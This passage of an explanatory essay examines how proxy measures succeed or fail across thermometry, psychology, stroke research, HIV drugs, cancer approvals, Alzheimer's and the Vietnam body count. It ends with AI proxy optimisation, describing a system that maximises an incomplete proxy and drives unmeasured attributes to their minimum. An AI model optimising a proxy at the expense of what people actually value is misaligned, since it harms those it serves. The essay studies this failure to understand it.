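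Repetition can remove an error, as in an example from Daniel Fahrenheit's work that the NYU notes retell. Fahrenheit wanted the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the vessel warmed or cooled them. To prevent this, the vessel had to start at the temperature of the mixture, which he was trying to find. Chang's solution is to guess a starting temperature for the vessel, measure the mixture, set the vessel to the measured temperature and repeat. Suppose the true answer is 60 degrees and the vessel contributes a tenth of the result. If the vessel starts at 50, the mixture reads 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59. With the vessel at 59, the next mixture reads 59.9, and the one after that 59.99.

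The readings converge because each round passes on only a tenth of the previous error. The notes contrast this with Newton's method for solving equations, which can move away from the answer if the first guess is bad.

Thermometry as a whole converged partly because its instruments had different faults. Regnault could change the glass, the gas or the density as often as he liked and see which change moved the reading. Another reason was that one real quantity affected all the instruments. Isaac (2018), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, argues that structure that exists before anyone measures it limits which results such procedures can converge on. The potter Josiah Wedgwood, for instance, measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. In Chang's view, each was as poorly founded as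 Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

### A network of predictions

Agreement is weaker evidence in psychology, where tests often share their faults. Three questionnaires about honesty may agree because all three measure how much people want to look honest. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a broader check in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure. To assess it, researchers write down what their theory predicts about that quality and check whether the scores match. Scores on an anxiety test, for example, should be higher among people who seek treatment for anxiety, rise before an exam and fall after successful therapy. Cronbach and Meehl called the set of predictions a nomological network. One confirmed prediction is weak evidence,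 but a test that measured something else would be unlikely to satisfy all of them.

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing the correlations. Suppose psychologists measure children's anxiety and shyness, each with a questionnaire and with ratings from classmates. The two measures of anxiety should correlate well (the convergent test), and they should correlate better with each other than the anxiety questionnaire does with the shyness questionnaire (a discriminant test). If the two anxiety measures correlate at 0.3 and the two questionnaires at 0.6, the questionnaire scores probably reflect how children fill in questionnaires more than how anxious they are.

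Psychologists have applied these ideas extensively to measures of implicit bias. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT). In its race version, people use two keys to sort Black and white faces and good and bad words as fast as they can. Most people who aren't Black are faster when "Black" shares a key with "bad" than when it shares one with "good". Psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of an automatic association that people may not report or know about.

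The race Implicit Association Test (IAT) does poorly on convergence. Replication Index's *defund implicit bias research* (2020), a critic's blog post, collects the figures. When people took the test twice, their scores correlated at 0.4 within a few hours and at 0.22 to 0.30 over a few days. Two similar race IATs in the same session correlated at only about 0.2. An individual's score is therefore very noisy. Implicit measures do better on some other subjects, such as Democrats versus Republicans, where scores correlate at 0.70 with people's stated preferences.

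Researchers have also compared implicit measures with behaviour, and reviews put the average correlation between 0.10 and 0.28. Many people wanted to change automatic associations to reduce discrimination or addiction, so they needed to know whether behaviour changes when the measure does. A correlation alone can't show this. Extra heartbeats were correlated with death too, but suppressing them with drugs did not reduce deaths.

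In *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) gathered 492 experiments, with 87,418 participants, that could answer this. In each experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to different procedures and then gave them an implicit test. Some procedures tried to change the association itself, for example by showing people pictures of admired Black people and disliked white people. Others gave people a goal, such as appearing unbiased, or tired them with a mental task. Forscher and colleagues sorted the procedures into 12 categories, including neutral ones, and used network meta-analysis, which can compare two procedures that were never tested against each other if other experiments compared each of them with a third.

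Procedures in seven of the categories changed implicit scores, but by less than 0.3 standard deviations on average. The true effects may be smaller, because the published results showed signs of bias towards positive findings. Effects on behaviour were mostly smaller than those on implicit scores. Weakening an association directly moved implicit scores by 0.23 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.10. But threatening people, for example with having to give a speech before judges, changed behaviour by 0.39 standard deviations and implicit scores by only 0.05.

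The team then estimated how much of each procedure's effect on behaviour occurred through the change in implicit scores. This is close to testing a surrogate endpoint against Prentice's criterion. Only 63 samples had enough data for the calculation, and none of the estimates was distinguishable from zero.

There are reasons not to dismiss the measures on this evidence. Over 80% of the samples consisted entirely of university students, and only 3% used procedures that took more than one session. Many of the behavioural measures were weak because they recorded a single act, such as how close someone sat to a Black person, or only what people intended to do. Noise in the implicit and behavioural measures could hide a real link between them. Some procedures told people how to fake the test, which changes the score without changing the underlying association. Studies of new attitudes support the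 measures more. In one, researchers randomly attributed unfamiliar policies to Democrats or Republicans, and people's implicit attitudes mediated the effect on their stated opinions, both immediately and five days later. Forscher and colleagues also note that a 1969 review found only a weak link between openly stated attitudes and behaviour, but better theory and measurement later revived the idea that the two are linked.

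They also suggest that automatic associations may be a "scar" left by a society in which certain ideas repeatedly appear together, and that these associations may cause very little themselves. If so, implicit measures could still help predict how common discrimination is in a population, but trying to reduce it by changing people's scores would be misguided. The meta-analysis cannot show which of these explanations is correct.

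When a prediction in a network fails, it is often unclear whether the test, the theory or the experiment is at fault. The physicist Pierre Duhem had made the same point about physics, where an experiment can only count against a whole group of assumptions at once. Regnault avoided most of the difficulty by assuming very little. Psychologists who predict behaviour from an implicit score have to assume much more, including that automatic associations affect the behaviour they chose and that they measured it well. Because of these assumptions, the results count heavily against using a change in implicit scores as evidence that a training programme has reduced discrimination, but they don't show that automatic associations are harmless or unreal.

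### Rats in place of patients

When experiments on the target are too dangerous, slow or expensive, researchers can study another system they expect to work the same way. The phage group studied heredity in viruses that infect bacteria, and AI researchers build model organisms of misalignment, which are models deliberately given a bad trait. The method depends on the two systems sharing the mechanism being studied.

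Stroke researchers had good reason to expect this of rodents. Most strokes happen when something blocks an artery in the brain, and the tissue beyond the blockage begins to die. *The IMPROVE Guidelines*, a guide to stroke experiments in rodents, states that rodents and humans appear to share most of the damaging processes. Researchers therefore blocked an artery in rats or mice, gave some of them a drug meant to protect the brain and measured the volume of dead tissue.

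Few stroke treatments that worked in animals have worked in patients. *1,026 Experimental Treatments in Acute Stroke* (O'Collins, Macleod and colleagues, 2006) found that doctors had given 114 of the 1,026 candidates to stroke patients. In the kind of animal experiment thought closest to human stroke, the treatment beat the control in 62% of results and did worse in only 4%. *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?* (van der Worp, Howells and colleagues, 2010) put the number of protective treatments that reportedly worked in animals at about 500. Only two had worked in patients: aspirin, and the clot-dissolving drug alteplase if doctors gave it very early. Tirilazad reduced stroke damage by an average of 26% across 16 animal studies, but *Are researchers moving away from animal models*, an analysis of opinion papers, lists it among the drugs that increased patients' risk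 of death.

Animal results did not always determine which drugs were given to patients. Doctors reported using about half of the 114 treatments in patients before anyone reported testing them in the standard animal experiment. Treatments that reached patients reduced the damage in animals by 31% on average and the others by 24%, a difference that could be due to chance. Part of the failure may therefore come from how people chose the drugs. But NXY-059 failed in a large trial despite having one of the best animal records. It reduced the damage by 43% on average and met all ten of O'Collins and colleagues' criteria for breadth of testing, such as experiments in at least two laboratories and two species.

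Van der Worp and colleagues list several differences between the animals and the patients:

| | Typical animal study | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Age and health | Young and healthy; about 10% of studies used animals with high blood pressure | Mostly elderly; up to 75% have high blood pressure |
| Start of treatment | A median of 10 minutes after the blockage, in a review of five drugs | Much later, since patients first have to reach a hospital |
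| Measure of success | Volume of dead tissue after 1 to 3 days | How well the patient functions after 3 months |

The delay is the easiest of these differences to connect to the failures, because a drug that works only within minutes cannot help someone who reaches a hospital hours later. The animal experiments are a proxy for patients, and their measure of success, the volume of dead tissue, is a second proxy that in patients is at best moderately related to how well they function. Nobody has worked out how much each difference contributed. There may also be a deeper difference in how damage develops after blood flow returns. In many animal experiments, researchers reopen the artery, give the drug and measure how much it limits further damage. *The dilemma of neuroprotection trials in times of successful endovascular recanalization* suggests that damage develops differently in patients at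 this stage, which would leave most of them with little for such a drug to prevent.

Bad experiments added to the problem. In most of the reviews van der Worp and colleagues compiled, fewer than half of the animal studies reported assigning animals to treatments at random, and fewer still reported that the people assessing outcomes didn't know which animals had received the drug. Leaving failures unpublished may account for about a third of the benefit found in reviews of animal stroke studies. Of 525 publications on stroke, only ten reported no significant benefit or harm.

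Researchers disagree about whether even alteplase counts as a success for the animal models. *Are researchers moving away from animal models* points out that doctors tried clot-dissolving drugs in stroke because they had worked in heart attacks, and used animals mainly to set the dose. *Resveratrol and Curcumin in Stroke Therapy*, a review from August 2026, credits animal studies with predicting the drug's benefit, the risk of bleeding and the loss of benefit when treatment is delayed. Both accounts could be true, since a model can predict a result correctly without being the reason for the trial.

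Stroke researchers have since made their animal experiments much more rigorous. *Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions* (Lamb, Nagarkatti and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of six American laboratories that tested six treatments on 2,615 rodents. A separate centre assigned the treatments at random and packed the drugs in identical vials. The network began with young, healthy mice and later added old mice, obese mice and rats with high blood pressure. Its main outcome was the animals' behaviour after 30 days. The researchers dropped treatments that looked futile along the way, leaving only uric acid.

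Uric acid has not yet shown an overall benefit in patients, although in an earlier trial, 45 patients who also had their clot removed mechanically seemed to do better, according to *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials*. Researchers planned another trial in patients of that kind, and the drug nerinetide shows why they need one. Nerinetide also failed in its first large trial but seemed to help patients who had not received alteplase. *Beyond Recanalization*, a review from September 2026, reports that in a second trial, which enrolled 850 such patients, 45% of those on nerinetide recovered their independence, against 46% on placebo.

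The best recent results come from edaravone dexborneol, a combination of two compounds. *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era* reports that 67% of patients on the combination had little or no disability after 90 days, against 59% on edaravone alone. That comparison doesn't show how much better the combination is than no drug. In a trial of a version that dissolves under the tongue, the figures were 64% and 55%. The benefit was less certain in a trial where doctors gave the drug before removing the clot. Wang and Ye (2026), in *Adjuvant neuroprotective therapies for acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era*, report that 55.0% of those patients regained their independence, against 49.6% on placebo, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. In January 2026, *Feasibility of a Multi-Laboratory Model of Middle Cerebral Artery Thromboembolic Stroke*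 still stated that no protective drug had succeeded in human trials and clinical practice. The edaravone dexborneol results make that too sweeping, but more than a thousand candidates have produced only one partial success. Until at least 2010, the search for protective drugs in animals was mostly a diversion, while drugs that dissolve clots were already helping patients.

### The errors each method misses

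Physicists could make much progress by comparing thermometers because every thermometer responds directly to the heat of the thing it touches. If two of them disagreed, at least one was wrong, and Regnault could see this without knowing the true temperature. Comparison cannot reveal an error that all the instruments share, even with more thermometers of the same kind. Checking the air thermometer for such an error required a definition of temperature that did not depend on air.

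A network of predictions can catch some errors that tests share, because it links the test to things that aren't tests. But if the network for implicit bias contains only correlations, it cannot show whether the bias causes discrimination, since a biased society could produce both the scores and the discrimination. To find out, researchers have to change the scores and observe real behaviour. The network therefore has to include observations of the target where people want to use the test.

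Stand-in systems most need to be checked later against the target, because an experiment on rats cannot reveal how rats differ from patients. Random assignment and blinding make the result for rats more trustworthy, but if a drug protects only rodent brains, six careful laboratories will all get the same misleading result. Only trials in patients can reveal this, and each trial supports the model only for treatments that work in a similar way. The success of alteplase is evidence that rodents are a fair guide to drugs that dissolve clots, but it is weak evidence that they are a fair guide to drugs meant to keep brain cells alive.

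## When does outcome data correct a field that relies on a proxy?

Sales of encainide and flecainide collapsed after CAST counted deaths, so outcome data corrected a field that had relied on a bad proxy. Outcome data do not always have this effect. They may come too late or be hard to interpret, and sometimes nobody acts on them.

Outcome data is more likely to correct a field when outcomes appear soon and often, since a field that gets an answer every day can test far more ideas than one that waits ten years. Researchers also need to be able to trace a bad result to the proxy, even when the patients, the dose or chance could also explain it. Someone must have a duty or a strong reason to act on the data. And people must be able to survive the failure and try again, as they can after a wrong weather forecast but might not after a powerful AI system misbehaves.

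### Weather forecasts

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and a computer uses the laws of physics to calculate what happens next. Within days, forecasters know how wrong the forecast was. In *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) call this a fundamental advantage over many other sciences, because forecasters score their work daily across the whole globe.

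One standard score uses the height at which air pressure drops to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. This height, roughly 5 km, varies from place to place, and a map of it shows the large-scale flow of the air. Forecasters first subtract the normal height for each place and time of year. Call the remaining difference f in the forecast and a in the actual weather. The score is the correlation between the two across the map:

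score = Σ(f·a) / √(Σf² · Σa²)

Without the subtraction, a forecast that contained only the usual contrast between the tropics and the poles would score well. A score above 60% means the forecast is useful, and one above 80% means it is very accurate.

Forecasts three to ten days ahead have gained about one day of skill per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as good as a five-day forecast in 2005. The Irish Times' *Talking about the weather* reports that one-week forecasts have become about as good as a typical three-day forecast was in 1980.

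Forecasters can often trace an error to its source. The six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 was badly wrong over Europe. Researchers traced the error back along the path of an atmospheric wave to the tropical east Pacific, where there were few wind measurements and even the 24-hour forecast had been poor. When they reran the forecast but kept that region close to the real weather, the error over Europe fell by about half.

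The score is itself a proxy, since the public wants to know about rain and storms, not the 500-hectopascal height. The "actual" height also depends partly on the model, because forecasters estimate it by combining observations with a short-range forecast. But they also score forecasts of rain and tropical cyclones separately, and they test whether it rains on about 70% of the occasions when the forecast gave a 70% chance. If the main score improved while these other results got worse, they would soon notice.

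Forecasters could use daily scores to see which changes worked, but progress was still slow because researchers had to invent the changes first. They needed more than ten years to develop the technique that let them make full use of satellite data, and Bauer and colleagues still count finding the causes of a complex model's biases among the field's main challenges.

Forecasters also get outcome data without organising a trial, because the weather happens whether or not anyone is testing a forecast. In medicine, someone usually has to decide to collect the data and pay for years of follow-up.

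### CD4 counts and viral load

HIV destroys CD4 cells, the immune cells whose count Fleming used as an example of a misleading proxy in pregnant women. Zidovudine (AZT), an early HIV drug, blocks an enzyme that the virus needs to copy itself. In people who already had AIDS or serious symptoms, it reduced deaths over an average of four months. Doctors hoped that people would benefit even more if they started the drug before symptoms appeared. *Zidovudine in asymptomatic human immunodeficiency virus infection* (1990) reported an American trial in symptom-free people with low CD4 counts. The trial ended early, after an average follow-up of about a year, because the drug had delayed disease progression.

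*Concorde* (Concorde Coordinating Committee, 1994), a longer trial in Britain, Ireland and France, randomly assigned 1,749 symptom-free people to start zidovudine immediately or to take a placebo until they became ill. From October 1989, doctors could also give zidovudine to people in the placebo group whose CD4 count stayed low. The median follow-up was 3.3 years.

| | Immediate zidovudine | Deferred zidovudine |
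|---|---|---|
| Median change in CD4 count after 3 months (cells per microlitre) | +20 | −9 |
| AIDS or death within 3 years | 18% | 18% |
| Alive after 3 years | 92% | 94% |

The difference in CD4 counts lasted for up to three years and was far too large to be due to chance. The small difference in survival, which favoured waiting, could easily have been due to chance.

If the Concorde investigators had judged zidovudine by how long CD4 counts took to fall to a certain level, they might have stopped the trial early and declared the drug a success. Another trial, in Europe and Australia, had counted a fall in CD4 count below 350 as one of its outcomes and reported that zidovudine helped. When the Concorde investigators added the same outcome to their own data, they found a highly significant benefit, which came largely from the CD4 counts.

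Short follow-up was a problem as well as CD4 counts. Over a shorter period, the Concorde results were compatible with those of the American trial, because early treatment seemed to delay the first symptoms for a while. The American trial measured real illness, but its one year of follow-up was too short to show whether the benefit would last.

Researchers published doubts about CD4 counts while the Concorde trial was still running. *Surrogate endpoints*, a 1993 article, cites papers from 1990 onwards that discussed the problem, and says that changes in the count were less closely related to illness and survival than researchers would have liked. Researchers could therefore have known that the proxy was doubtful, but they needed a long trial to learn that it would mislead them about early zidovudine. Concorde began in October 1988 and produced its first results in April 1993.

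Concorde's result has other possible explanations. Nearly half of the deferred group took zidovudine at some point, although the group spent only 16% of the time before symptoms on it, compared with 81% for the immediate group. The trial could also have missed a reduction in AIDS and death smaller than about a fifth. The investigators suggested that the rise in CD4 cells might have been too small and brief to help, or that the drug had moved poorly functioning cells into the blood.

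The Wellcome Foundation, which supplied the drug, had representatives on the Concorde trial's coordinating committee, and they declined to endorse the report. Even so, American recommendations changed after the trial. Doctors had been advised to give zidovudine to all symptom-free people with CD4 counts between 200 and 500, and now they could also choose to wait.

Some doctors then drew too broad a conclusion from Concorde, which had tested one drug taken alone. The virus can become resistant to that drug. According to *When to start antiretroviral treatment?*, the trial was one reason many scientists, doctors and activists hesitated to support early treatment in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when much better drug combinations were available. US guidelines lowered the CD4 count for starting treatment to 350 in 2001 and 200 in 2003. They raised it to 350 in 2007 and 500 in 2009, then dropped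 the CD4 criterion in 2013. The Concorde investigators had written that researchers would have to reopen the question if better drugs appeared.

Researchers meanwhile had a better proxy in viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood. A group of scientists from companies, universities and government compared how far treatment lowered viral load with who later became ill or died. FDA's *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements* (2002) reports that in several analyses of more than 5,000 patients from multiple trials, people whose viral load fell more had a lower risk of illness and death. This held for patients with high and low CD4 counts, with and without previous HIV treatment, and on different drug combinations.

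In July 1997 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether it could approve HIV drugs based on viral load, and they unanimously agreed that it could. A drug could get early approval by lowering viral load for about 24 weeks and full approval by keeping it down for at least 48. As a check, the advisers also wanted CD4 counts, the earlier proxy, to change in the direction that the viral load implied.

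Seachrist, a journalist who covered the meeting, reported that the committee's chair called the data extraordinarily strong but insisted on further studies after approval. Treatment Action Group's *New Drug Dilemmas*, a statement by patient advocates, supported the change but objected that the FDA had arranged no presentations on past failures of surrogates. Trials of zidovudine and related drugs gave some grounds for caution, since two comparisons could show similar differences in viral load but not in AIDS and death. Fleming later said in his talk for the Institute of Medicine that an undetectable viral load for a year was probably a reliable surrogate in patients with very low CD4 counts, but that its meaning for newly infected people was much more complicated.

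The FDA had another reason to accept viral load in 1997. Combination therapy worked so well that far fewer patients fell ill, and the agency concluded that requiring a trial that measured illness and death for every new drug was no longer feasible. Researchers had been able to check viral load against outcomes because they had data from years when many patients were still getting sick and dying. They would have struggled to do this if they had waited until good treatment was widespread.

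Viral load was a proxy that helped HIV research move toward effective treatment. CD4 counts, another proxy, misled researchers about the benefit of giving zidovudine before symptoms appeared, but the error lasted only a few years because the Concorde trial also recorded illness and death.

### Accelerated approval of cancer drugs

Nobody was required to run the Concorde trial, but the US accelerated approval programme, which dates from 1992, tries to make such trials compulsory. According to ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026), the FDA may approve a drug for a serious condition if it improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, and the manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial to verify that benefit. Fleming ranks such surrogates below validated ones and above measures that only correlate with the outcome. The FDA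 had granted 333 accelerated approvals based on a surrogate by the end of June 2025, according to its *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025).

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, checked what happened next. They counted each use of a drug separately, because the FDA can approve one drug for several cancers. For the 46 uses approved between 2013 and 2017, more than five years had passed:

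| Result of the confirmatory trial | Number |
|---|---|
| Longer survival or better quality of life | 20 (43%) |
| Neither | 19 (41%) |
| No result yet | 7 (15%) |

The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, and the approvals of another 10 had been withdrawn. Only 20 of the 46 had been shown to help patients live longer or better, so at least nine of the 29 received regular approval without that evidence.

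This was possible because a confirmatory trial can measure another surrogate. Liu and colleagues also examined all 48 conversions among the approvals of 2013 to 2023. The FDA based 19 on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies), and seven on tumour shrinkage, five of which also took into account how long the shrinkage lasted. It granted the remaining one despite a negative trial. In advanced cancer, most surrogates of this kind have performed poorly in tests of trial-level association.

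In 30 of the 48 cases, the regular approval was also for a different use from the original one, often for patients at an earlier stage of treatment. Evidence from these patients may be a poor guide to whether the drug helps the people for whom the FDA first approved it. Once the FDA converts an accelerated approval to a regular one, it also has less power to demand further trials or remove the drug from the market. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) quotes Cliff making this point, and adds that larger or longer trials might still change some of the results.

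Defenders of the accelerated approval programme judge it by how many approvals are later converted to regular ones. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (2022), by Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues at the drug company Amgen, called the programme largely successful because half of all approvals had been converted, in a median of 3.2 years. Friends of Cancer Research's *30 years of accelerated approval* also treats a similar figure, 189 of 344, as a sign of success. But a conversion counts as outcome data only if the trial behind it measured the outcome. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (December 2025) covered 90 cancer uses approved between 2012 and 2020. The approval status of 51 was "verified", but only 27 of the 90 had evidence of longer survival. For 30 there was no such evidence, and for 33 it was unknown. Some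 of these drugs may have helped patients in other ways, such as by delaying symptoms, so the share that were useful may be higher than the share that prolonged life.

Confirmatory trials that show a high benefit also tend to finish sooner. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found in 2025 that these trials took a median of 2.3 years, compared with 3.9 years for the others. An early count of the results will therefore make the drugs look better than they are, and a long wait suggests that a drug is less likely to show a high benefit. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* followed 167 cancer drug uses given accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022, and 34 were still waiting for a decision in August 2024.

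A company that already sells a drug has little reason to hurry a trial that might end its sales. Patients may not want to join either, because they could be assigned to the comparison group, whereas their doctor can prescribe them the drug. *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is “Underway”*, a summary by the law firm Crowell, notes that more than a year after approval, some companies had not settled the plan of their confirmatory trial or enrolled any patients.

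In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require companies to have the trial underway before it approves the drug, and to set enrolment targets and a completion date. The FDA can also withdraw approval through a faster procedure if the company does not make a proper effort to complete the trial. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that companies must describe their progress about every 180 days. The FDA explained how it planned to use these powers in draft guidance in December 2024 and January 2025. Even before the new law, the time to withdrawal had fallen from 9.9 to 3.6 years in the cohort of Liu and colleagues.

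Doctors seem to respond to outcome data once they have it. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, describes cancer drugs that lost one approved use but stayed on sale for another. Their use declined after a negative confirmatory trial.

The accelerated approval programme exists for drugs whose surrogates are unproven, so everyone involved in an approval could know that the surrogate was unproven, but not which drugs would fail. Until recently the programme used outcome data mainly to judge one drug at a time. BioCentury's *CDER Director George Tidmarsh's biomarker comments, in his own words* (2025) reports that Tidmarsh, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said in October 2025 that the agency would review past accelerated approvals and compare the surrogates with what happened to patients. Such a comparison could draw on more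 than 30 years of cases and show which surrogates to stop using.

### Amyloid in Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's disease takes decades to develop. Clumps (plaques) of a protein called amyloid beta build up in the brain many years before memory fails, and since the early 1990s the leading theory has been that this build-up sets off the disease. Genetic evidence supports this theory. Rare mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid cause dementia in middle age, and a variant found in Iceland that lowers amyloid production protects against the disease. But carriers have had higher or lower amyloid levels all their lives, while most drug trials enrolled patients who already had symptoms.

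A vaccine against amyloid provided early evidence that removing plaque might not stop dementia. Its developers stopped giving it in 2002 because some patients developed brain inflammation. Clive Holmes and colleagues followed up the participants and reported in 2008 that some had died with severe dementia although almost no plaque was left in their brains. Several drugs that block an enzyme needed to make amyloid also failed, and some made patients' thinking slightly worse.

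Researchers could explain such failures without giving up the theory. Some drugs removed little amyloid plaque, and others may have been given too late. In several early trials, researchers had chosen patients by their symptoms, and later brain scans showed that a sizeable minority had no amyloid build-up. A drug that clears amyloid could not have helped them, so these trials were a poor test of the theory.

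Later antibodies did clear large amounts of plaque, in patients whose scans had confirmed it. The main trials rated memory, judgement and daily life on a scale from 0 to 18, on which higher scores are worse. The table shows how much less patients worsened on the drug than on placebo:

| Antibody | Length of trial | Benefit in points |
|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab (high dose) | 18 months | 0.39 in one trial, −0.03 in the other |
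| Gantenerumab | 27 months | 0.31 and 0.19, neither statistically significant |
| Lecanemab | 18 months | 0.45 |
| Donanemab | about 18 months | 0.70 |

Biogen stopped both trials of its drug aducanumab in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure, then argued from the fuller data that one had succeeded. The FDA's outside advisers opposed approval, but in June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval because the drug removed amyloid. Outcome data existed but conflicted, so the FDA relied on the proxy. Clinical Leader (2026), a trade publication, points out that the agency had little experience with amyloid drugs at the time. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. Lecanemab and donanemab received full approval in 2023 and 2024, after trials that measured patients' decline.

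Lecanemab and donanemab are the best evidence that targeting amyloid brought research closer to an effective treatment. Over 18 months, patients on lecanemab worsened by 1.21 points and those on placebo by 1.66, so the drug slowed decline by 27%. If decline is steady, the treated patients ended the trial about where the placebo patients had been at 13 months. Donanemab slowed decline by 29%. Both drugs clear plaque thoroughly, while gantenerumab, which failed, cleared less than its developers had expected. This is roughly what one would expect if removing amyloid helps and drugs have to remove most of it.

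Critics reply that the benefit is too small to matter. Doctors usually put the smallest change they would notice in a patient at one or two points on this scale. Defenders answer that this threshold is for changes in one person and does not apply to an average difference between groups, which might also grow with longer treatment. The drugs also have serious side effects. Scans showed brain swelling in about 13% of patients on lecanemab and 24% of those on donanemab, mostly without symptoms, but a few patients died. Some patients may have guessed from the side effects that they were on the drug, which could have influenced their ratings. Sarah Ackley and colleagues pooled 14 trials in 2021 and found that lowering amyloid had little or no effect on thinking, but their data predated the successful trials and included drugs that removed little plaque.

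Critics also argue that amyloid diverted money and talent from rival ideas, such as work on inflammation or on tau, another protein that builds up in the disease. Nobody can properly compare amyloid with these rivals, because although none has produced a drug that clearly slows the disease more, they also had less support. It is fairer to criticise how researchers tested the theory. By 2008 they could have known that clearing plaque does not rescue patients with advanced dementia, though they had no way to know then whether clearing it earlier and more thoroughly would help. They also ran large trials without checking that the patients had amyloid or that the drug removed it.

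The lecanemab and donanemab results make it hard to argue that amyloid plays no part in the decline. They do not settle whether it causes most of the decline or only a small part, because patients in these trials already had symptoms and may have had damage that no longer depended on amyloid. Researchers have therefore started trials of both drugs in people who have amyloid but no symptoms. If these people decline as often as untreated people even after their amyloid is cleared, defenders of the theory will no longer be able to argue that treatment came too late.

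## What happens when people or machines optimise the proxy?

People often change their behaviour when their pay or promotion depends on a number, and AI models change when developers train them to raise one, whereas the plaque in a patient's brain does not change because a drug company measures it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law now usually means something simpler, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The psychologist Donald Campbell, who had helped to devise the 1959 method for comparing traits and tests, proposed a similar law about social statistics. He argued that the more officials base decisions on a statistic, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it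 should monitor.

### Four ways the link breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort these failures into four kinds:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score is partly noise, so choosing high scorers also means choosing lucky ones | The pupils with the top marks probably had some luck on the day |
| Extremal | High scores lie in a range where the old relation no longer holds | Gauges read too low in winds stronger than their makers planned for, so the readings understate the likely damage |
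| Causal | Acting to raise the proxy changes its relation to the target | A teacher coaches pupils in exam technique, and marks rise without any gain in learning |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | In colonial India, people supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

Regressional failure is unavoidable with any imperfect measure, but it is also the mildest kind. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and the quality and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. People who score 10 points above the mean are then, on average, only 5 points above it in true quality. Choosing the highest scorer is still the best policy, and stricter selection still raises quality, but by less than it raises scores.

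The other kinds of failure can make the target worse. The arrhythmia drugs were a causal failure, because they improved the proxy but killed patients by another route (the surrogate paradox). The ACCORD trial, in which deaths rose when doctors pushed blood sugar down to normal, may be an extremal one. Neither case involved dishonesty. In an adversarial failure, the people who produce the numbers have their own reasons to want them high, as American officers did in Vietnam.

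### The body count in Vietnam

American units in Vietnam reported how many enemy fighters they had killed, and their superiors used the total as a main measure of results. Secretary of Defense McNamara wanted numerical signs of progress. An abstract published by START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, lists the body count among the figures that his department presented to the public and Congress, along with weapons seized and areas "cleared" of insurgents.

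The careers of officers in the field depended on the count. Douglas Kinnard, who served in Vietnam and later became a political scientist, once overheard a colonel tell a general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders were not hard to find. The story appears in Kinnard's obituary, *Douglas Kinnard Army Brigadier General and Professor Dies at 91* (2013).

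Kinnard knew the figures well because he had run operations analysis at the American headquarters in 1966 and 1967. In 1974 he sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had held commands in the war, and promised them anonymity. Jones (2026), writing for the US Army War College, reports that 64% of them replied. Of these, 61% said that body counts were "often inflated". History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes one general who wrote that many commanders had filed false reports to avoid losing their posts, and another who shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies.

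These opinions were collected after the fact, so they can't show how large the inflation was, and the third of generals who didn't reply may have thought differently. But the generals had little reason to exaggerate a fault in an army they had helped to run. An accurate count might also have been a poor guide to who was winning. In the same survey, 55% called the kill ratio, which compares enemy deaths with American ones, a misleading way to estimate progress. Because the ratio includes the inflated count, we can't tell whether they objected to the inflation, to measuring progress by deaths, or to both.

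### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy can fail even when everybody reports it honestly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world as a list of attributes, all of which people want more of. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A person asks a robot to improve the world but can describe only some of the attributes, so the robot maximises a proxy that depends only on those.

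They prove that if the robot settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy and score better, so it would not have settled.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers optimise only revenue and engagement. The true value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two of the four they choose.

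Neth works through a smaller case with two attributes, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. The true value is x + y, neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them as follows:

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

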